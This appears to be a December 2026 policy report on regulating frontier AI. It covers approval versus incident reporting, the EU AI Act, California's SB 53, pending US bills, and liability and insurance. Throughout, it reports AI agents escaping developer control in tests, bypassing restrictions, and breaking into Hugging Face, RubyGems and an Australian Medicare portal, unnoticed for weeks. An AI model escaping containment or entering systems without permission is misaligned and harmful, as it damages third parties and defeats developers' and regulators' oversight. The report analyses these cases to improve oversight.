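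In June, the company publishes its risk report and releases Heron on the same day. Outside researchers may notice that the report is thin, but by then criminals can already buy access to Heron. The next thing officials hear about may be an attack on a water plant.

Under pre-deployment approval, the company applies in April for permission to release Heron in June. Government testers find that it can take over industrial controllers and refuse permission until the company has added safeguards and they have retested it, so customers never get the dangerous version. But the rule would not have prevented the escape in April or a theft of the weights in May. If it covered only public release, the company could also use Heron internally throughout, perhaps to write its successor's code.

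The extra step helps more if the government runs its own tests. Suppose the company's tests and the government's tests each miss a danger like Heron's 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 9% of the time. If the government mainly reads the company's results, it will tend to miss what the company missed, and the figure stays close to 30%.

Approval therefore protects better against a dangerous release, while incident reports are more useful against what happens before it. A law with both rules, connected by emergency orders, would provide three chances to stop Heron, compared with at most one under either rule alone.

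### After the November elections

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many of those voters may have cared mostly about data centres' demand for power and water, so the poll is ambiguous as a mandate for frontier safety. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

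*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators. President Trump, who has preferred voluntary measures, could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A frontier law before 2029 will therefore probably need either substantial Republican support or a change of mind from Trump. One possible route for him is to turn his own accord into law, which its signatories are open to.

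Some Republicans are interested. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails. Disclosure and outside audits look easiest to pass. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo said the large developers and safety advocates already support them.

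Progress has been slow, however. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Senate negotiations will also change, because Thune is about to lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz is about to lose control of its Commerce Committee.

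Democrats are also divided. Lieu and the other chairs of a Democratic commission on AI rejected the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan as a basis for productive talks. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work.

Trahan is meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, her new version would widen incident reporting, add the duties on recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would probably suit the Democratic majority better, but without a Republican co-author it would be less likely to win the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

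## What do the AI laws already in force require, and what have they changed?

While Congress debates new rules, the leading American developers must already obey two laws on severe AI risks, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both require developers to assess those risks and report certain incidents to an authority, but neither requires them to get permission before releasing a model.

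### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to models with "systemic risk". The broad definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

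A regulator would struggle to apply that definition case by case, so the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A developer can argue that a model above the EU threshold doesn't belong in the group, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below it. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in this group.

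Article 55 gives these developers four main duties:

- They must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, "without undue delay".
- They must adequately protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on from cyberattack.

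The fourth duty is the closest either law comes to a compulsory security standard for developers. But "adequate" could mean almost anything, and most of the detail is in a separate Code of Practice. The Code asks each signatory to specify which attackers its security should stop, including outside criminals and disloyal employees. RAND's third security level covers roughly the same attackers, who are much less capable than a leading state's best hackers.

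The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These commitments cover a model's whole life, including before its release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

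The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can now demand information, access a model to test it, and order a developer to correct a problem. It can also interview employees and cut a company off from the EU market, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion.

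Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The office is small. Earlier in 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and in July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. By comparison, Anthropic alone moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring.

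### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Fisher Phillips explains that SB 53, unlike that bill, does not require a kill switch or a fixed set of tests.

The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have the heaviest duties. SB 53 sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

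- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

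SB 53 also protects staff who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. These protections could matter more than the formal reports, because some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, one such fine is 0.002% of revenue, which is probably less than bad publicity would cost it.

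### Laws that have yet to take effect

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits. California has also enacted SB 813, on independent verifiers, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. These two California laws address a gap in SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but not to get an independent audit.

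| Duty | Law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models, report serious incidents | EU AI Act | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
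| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| Undergo an independent audit every year | SB 315 | Begins in 2028 |

### Published frameworks before and after

The twelve developers that METR counted had all published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 began requiring them, so the law did not create the practice. Some may have published because they expected the law or because of the EU's rules, but most of the leading developers had started earlier and by choice.

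Under the law, a large developer that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty in California, whereas in 2024 it would mostly have faced criticism.

SB 53 has not stopped developers from weakening their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect. The law requires a developer to give reasons for such a change but sets no minimum level of safety. It may encourage vaguer promises, which are harder to break, but finding out whether it has would take a careful comparison of old and new frameworks.

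### One attack under two reporting laws

The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of the incident-reporting rules. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass death, and nobody was hurt in the attack.

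That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but a lawyer could argue that they used every available means to solve a task and deceived no one. The attack arguably meets the condition about testing, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with little financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths.

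They wrote in July, before METR and OpenAI published detailed findings about the scale of the attack. Those findings strengthen the case for increased risk, but they took weeks to investigate, which supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection. A developer often can't know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

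New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the RAISE Act's shorter deadline will speed up reports without expanding the kinds of incidents that must be reported. Mandatory reports can still lack detail, because the state laws require little more than a date and a short description.

The EU's rules were clearer in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved. If both had been unreleased, the company would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

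Lawyers disagree about how far this exemption goes (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its scope matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a developer's most capable models are usually not yet released. The Code covers unreleased models more clearly, but only for companies that signed it.

### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This is some of the best evidence that a law has affected conduct. The companies might have told the Commission anyway, since they made the incidents public soon afterwards, but the Act gave them a reason to report and an office to contact.

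On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which have little bearing on catastrophic risk.

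Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information". For some AI products, a company may decline a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission require the information. The legal difference has mattered little so far because the companies that received the safety questions answered them.

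On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

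The Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the companies' answers show specific improvements made to satisfy the Act, they would be much better evidence than another published policy.

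Virkkunen said that information requests are usually the first step and that a formal investigation may follow. She did not mention a fine. In an open letter later that month, several campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the Act's most demanding duties depend heavily on what developers declare about themselves.

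Three months of questions is not unusually slow for a new regulator, but it is slow compared with the pace of AI development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten days after the first requests, and by 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had tested Astra's successor.

### California's case against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and failed to secure and monitor its tests, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

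The suit has two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both under laws much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could form part of that claim. But Bonta did not need an AI-specific law to sue OpenAI, so the suit is weak evidence that SB 53 itself can be enforced effectively.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would owe $400,000 together. Misleading statements could add many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The most important request for safety is a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works.

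During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies, and some may have been minor. But the number is far higher than readers of OpenAI's public statements in July would have guessed, which suggests that a regulator learns more by asking questions than by waiting for companies to report incidents that meet a narrow definition.

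The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating several developers, and 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, have sought information about the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

It is hard to credit any of this for OpenAI's stronger containment, because the company had started that work by August, right after the attack and before the subpoena and the Commission's first requests. The attack is the simplest explanation, though OpenAI may also have expected regulators to get involved.

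### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about this for about two months. The company found out at some point in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

No frontier AI law described here would clearly have forced OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

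| Rule | Would the incident count? | Time allowed after discovery | Who would receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, without injury or clear deception | 15 days | California |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not, for the same reason | 72 hours | New York |
| EU AI Act and Code | Doubtful, as the victim was outside the EU | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office |

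If the incident had counted under all three, a 72-hour or five-day limit would have expired before 10 September, when OpenAI actually gave notice, whatever day in August it found out. California's 15-day limit might not have helped, because a discovery on or after 26 August would have put the deadline on 10 September or later. None of the reports would have gone to the Australian government, though an official in California or Brussels might have chosen to pass the news on.

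Data breach laws don't fill this gap well either. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. In this case that was the victim, Australia's government, which could not warn anyone about an intrusion it had not noticed. Those laws also mostly protect personal information, which some confidential government files don't contain.

A better rule would require a developer to tell the owner of any system its agents enter without permission, within a few days of finding out, whether or not anyone is hurt. This would have shortened the second delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first, because every deadline in the table starts when the developer learns of the incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time to report, unless the law also requires monitoring.

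The EU comes closest to requiring such monitoring. Virkkunen says that under the AI Act developers must monitor their models once they are on the market, and the Commission has asked developers how they do this. A similar duty to monitor agents during training and testing would address the 2026 cases more directly.

### What data would show an effect

These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on catastrophic risk. SB 53 took effect eleven months ago, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers four months ago.

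More time alone will not let researchers measure what frontier AI laws have changed. They could compare breach notification laws state by state, but frontier AI laws all bind the same few companies. OpenAI is unlikely to run a weaker safety programme for Texas than for California, so when the RAISE Act takes effect in January, researchers will have no comparable group of developers that it does not affect. Smaller developers fall below the thresholds, but they also differ from OpenAI in almost every other way.

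Researchers would do better to track each company's escapes and unauthorised entries over time, using the same definition each year. They would also need to know how much the agents ran. If a developer recorded 80 escapes in one million test runs one year and 120 in four million the next, the count would have risen by half while the rate fell from 80 per million to 30.

It would be just as useful to record when an agent broke out, when the developer noticed and when the developer told the victim, because those dates would show whether monitoring had improved. If the typical time to discovery fell from two months to two days soon after a monitoring duty began, the law would deserve some of the credit, particularly if companies it didn't cover had not improved. Fewer and shorter escapes would still be only indirect evidence about catastrophes, which might come from a kind of failure that doesn't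 also cause minor incidents that can be counted.

Little of this is public. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. The state defines incidents so narrowly that the summary could list very few even in a bad year. The Commission's November questions should produce something closer to a full count for two companies. The Commission could ask the other developers the same questions every year and publish the totals without naming anyone.

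## Could liability and insurance do the work of regulation?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under a system that relied on liability, OpenAI rather than the government would decide how to build a test environment, and if the company's agents damaged someone else's servers, the owner could sue. In theory, the prospect of paying leads the company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

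Courts use two main liability rules. Strict liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, however careful they were, while negligence makes them pay only if they took less care than they should have. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*).

Negligence is hard to apply to frontier AI because a court has to decide how much care a company should have taken, and experts disagree about what makes a model safe. A company that took enough care also pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has too little reason to cut back on risky activities such as training ever more capable models. Strict liability avoids both problems but leads to more lawsuits.

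### Four considerations

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers generally know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. OpenAI can act on what its staff learn today, while a regulator has to find out, write a rule and revise it later. But this advantage is smaller than in most industries, because developers' own agents often surprise them. Liability also depends on victims noticing the harm. Australia's government, for example, could not have sued over the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI told it about the intrusion.

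Liability has limits that favour regulation. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer owns, and the developer might avoid paying even for harm it could afford if nobody could show that its model was responsible. Someone might also steal a model and use it from a country where no court could reach them.

Administrative cost is harder to judge. Courts act only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. But Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. With only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, a regulator could cost little compared with the harm at stake, so administrative cost is not a strong reason to prefer liability.

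Shavell concludes that, in general, the law should directly regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment, and leave typical accidents mainly to liability. Frontier AI can cause both harms that resemble typical accidents, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and serious hazards, such as an agent shutting down a region's water supply.

### When the harm is larger than the company

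Suppose a developer has assets of $500 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year would remove the risk, for a net gain to society of $3 billion a year.

The developer can't lose more than its $500 billion in assets, so its expected liability is 0.1% of that, or $0.5 billion a year. It would be spending $2 billion to save $0.5 billion, even if courts always found it responsible. It would need at least $2 trillion in assets for liability alone to make the precaution worthwhile.

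*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that negligence sometimes works better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.4 billion a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only $0.25 billion, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, if courts regard this precaution as sufficient care, the developer escapes all liability by taking it and saves the full $0.5 billion, so it takes the precaution. The developer would still skip the $2 billion precaution, which costs more than it could save under either rule.

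If courts would hold the developer responsible only half the time, its expected liability falls further, to $0.25 billion. The standard remedy is to double the damages, but a company that can pay only a tenth of $5 trillion would pay no more if it owed $10 trillion.

### Three proposed repairs

In the same example, the repairs that people have suggested would change the developer's incentive as follows:

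| Arrangement | What the developer saves each year by taking the precaution | Does it pay $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $0.5 billion | No |
| Punitive damages for near misses, set correctly | $5 billion | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $5 trillion, if the insurer can check the precaution | $5 billion | Yes |
| The same insurance, if the insurer can't check | Nothing | No |
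| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion on top of the developer's assets | $0.51 billion | No |
| A shared fund that caps each developer's payment at $100 billion | $0.1 billion | No |

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These would charge the developer for the risk of damages too large for it to pay. In the example, the amount it could not pay is $4.5 trillion. If near misses with the same cause happen 100 times as often as the catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $45 billion for each one, which it can afford.

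Punitive damages for near misses are the most promising fix in theory because they make the developer pay before a catastrophe and don't require an insurer with trillions of dollars. The difficulty is knowing whether one near miss in 100 would become a catastrophe. If a court thought the figure was one in 10,000, the right charge would be $450 million, and the evidence from a single incident could not settle which figure was correct. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards should rarely reach ten times the victim's loss, so an intrusion that did $1 million of damage would normally lead to less than $10 million in punitive damages. Legislators would probably have to change the law, and higher damages would give developers more reason to hide near misses.

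Under compulsory insurance, the developer instead pays a yearly premium to cover harm it could not pay for itself. If the insurer charges careful companies less, the developer has a reason to be careful. In the example, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year without the precaution and nothing with it.

But Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe their precautions. A fully insured company then pays the same premium whatever it does, and it no longer risks its own assets. An insurer can fairly easily confirm that a server has no internet connection, but it is much harder to tell whether a developer has trained its agents not to look for a way out.

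A smaller compulsory policy would be easier to buy but would do little about catastrophes. The fair premium for an extra $10 billion of cover is only $10 million a year, which would hardly influence a company this size. Governments could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) points out that such requirements can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A requirement of $5 trillion would probably exclude every developer and so amount to a ban.

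The Price–Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, offers a model for pooled cover. Each nuclear site must carry about $500 million of commercial insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute afterwards, up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act limits the industry's liability to about that sum and leaves Congress to deal with any further losses. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts discussed a version for AI at a congressional panel in October.

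A pool would guarantee victims some money even if the responsible developer went bankrupt. It could also give developers a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do through INPO. But capping each developer's contribution could weaken its incentive to prevent accidents. If five developers each promised up to $100 billion, the developer in the example would expect to pay only $0.1 billion a year for its own accidents, down from $0.5 billion without the pool. The full $500 billion would cover only a tenth of a $5 trillion loss. A better design would make a careless developer pay more than the others, but someone would have to judge who was careless, which is much of a regulator's job.

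### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business whose policy has such an exclusion may have no cover if its AI system harms someone, unless it buys a separate policy.

The insurance available to developers has been small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million would pay for many ordinary lawsuits but only 0.006% of the loss in the example.

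Experts at the October panel gave two reasons why AI risks are hard to price. The technology changes quickly, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. An insurer can cover thousands of houses because few burn down in the same year, and the premiums from the rest pay for the damage. If one flaw lets an AI agent into thousands of hospitals, they may all claim at once, leaving too few other premiums to cover the losses.

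Insurance is more useful for defensive security. Cyber insurers commonly ask about basic measures such as multifactor login and tested backups before they offer a policy. They have a financial reason to find out which measures reduce claims, and they can check most of them. This could lead a retailer or a bank to fix known weaknesses without a new law. It would do less for a small water utility that can't afford either the repairs or the policy.

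### Proving whose model did it

A claimant suing for negligence generally has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the claimant suffered a recognised injury, and that the failure caused the injury. Each of these can be difficult to prove with AI, but causation is often the hardest.

In May 2026 attackers uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a software package registry, which had to pause new registrations. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Those clues are suggestive, but a different attacker could have put the same letters in a package name. The best evidence would be in OpenAI's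 records, which a victim usually can't see before suing. Compulsory incident reports could help courts by recording the facts early.

Suppose investigators trace an attack to one of three developers' models, with a 40% chance that the first was responsible, 35% for the second and 25% for the third. American civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The victim could therefore lose against all three developers, even though one of their models was certainly responsible.

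Even when the model involved is known, several people may have contributed to the harm. A criminal may have given the order, a business may have connected the agent to its systems, and strangers may have removed an open-weight model's safeguards. A developer can also argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model if its own had refused. These arguments are weaker when a developer's agents escape from its own tests, as in the Hugging Face attack, because the developer built the model, set the task and ran the computers. Liability is therefore better suited to loss of control during testing than to misuse or theft, provided someone traces the agents back to their developer.

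Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift costs onto customers who signed them, but they don't normally stop a third party such as Hugging Face from suing the provider.

### Existing law and the new bills

Victims can already sue for negligence, and if a court treats an AI system as a product, they may be able to sue over a defect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told the October panel that legal responsibility would depend on the company's conduct and would not fall on the model.

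Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC's current investigation of AI developers will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. That could uncover far more than a single victim's lawsuit. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so its main tool would be an order to change how the company works, with fines if the company disobeys.

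Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, opposes new rules that would protect large AI companies from competitors. He is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, which first met in late October and is studying whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Its work matters partly because federal officials may have only existing law to use while the administration resists new legislation.

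Existing hacking law doesn't fit rogue agents well, because criminal liability generally depends on a person's state of mind and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. To address this, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* adds that federal and state attorneys general could sue to block such conduct.

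In a case like July's, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, since it was testing whether they could. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable given that its monitors were not running. The bill's criminal penalties also address the problem of limited assets, because the threat of prison can deter executives even if their company could never pay for the harm. However, "reasonable safeguards" is a vague standard for a criminal law, and prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

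The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because the victims of an escaped agent usually have no contract with the developer. The bill would make developers less likely to escape suit, but it would not give them more money to pay damages.

A much broader draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would make a developer and a business that used its AI jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. The victim could then generally collect the whole sum from either. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Victims would be more likely to receive full payment, but a business that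 was only slightly at fault might have to pay for most of a developer's mistake.

Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing on 30 September that developers facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. That modest claim is probably right, but it would be much harder to defend the claim that liability alone could prevent a catastrophe.

### Using liability and regulation together

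*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator doesn't know enough to require the right precautions at every company, while liability is too weak when companies can avoid being sued or can't pay damages. A rule can set a minimum, and liability can give companies a reason to go beyond it when they know of a cheap improvement.

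The developer in the earlier example could easily pay for smaller accidents. If it had a 5% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, its expected liability would be $500 million a year, equal to the expected harm. It would buy any precaution that removed the risk for less than that, even if no regulator required it. Many of these precautions, such as better monitoring of agents, would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A rule would still be needed for precautions that are worthwhile only because they reduce that chance.

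Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a company that follows the rules can still be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability, because fear of lawsuits can discourage innovation that benefits everyone. For frontier AI, reducing liability seems safer than removing it. If a developer followed an official 2027 containment standard and its staff discovered a new way for agents to escape in 2028, full immunity would take away a good financial reason to fix the flaw before the standard was updated.

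## What are the strongest objections to new regulation?

Critics expect most rules for frontier AI to go out of date quickly. A containment standard written in 2027, for example, might be out of date by 2028. Legislatures take years to change a law, and officials know less about the models than the companies that build them.

### Slow and poorly informed regulators

The slow pace of legislation in Washington supports the critics. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft on 4 June 2026. Even after they split it into smaller bills, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena. Six months later Congress had still not passed the draft's safety rules. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, shelved the next version and gave AISI the one after that to test. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, described new models as arriving almost weekly, as reported in Broadband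 Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

The EU took even longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

Officials are also short of money and experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would do much of the federal testing, had a budget of $15 million a year in June, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to small organisations' security is about 67 times that annual budget. The June draft would help by increasing the budget and allowing experts to be paid more than the normal federal scale permits. But even well-equipped testers misjudge the technology, as AISI did when it expected its hardest cyber range to last beyond 2026.

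However, developers are often surprised too. OpenAI took about two months to discover that one of its agents had entered an Australian government portal. Some rules also need much less expertise than others. An official can receive a report that a model escaped without understanding how the model works, and would learn a good deal from a series of such reports. Audits are harder. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from established standards bodies.

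The slowness of legislatures is also a poor reason to wait. If a law takes two years to have any effect, a Congress that waits for clear proof of danger will get protection two years after the proof. It makes more sense to keep technical details out of the statute and let an agency update them. The objection is still strong against detailed tests fixed in law and against an approval office without enough experts, but it has little force against incident reporting.

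### A moat around the largest companies

Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. For example, a rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion but 10% from one that earns $500 million, so the larger company might welcome it.

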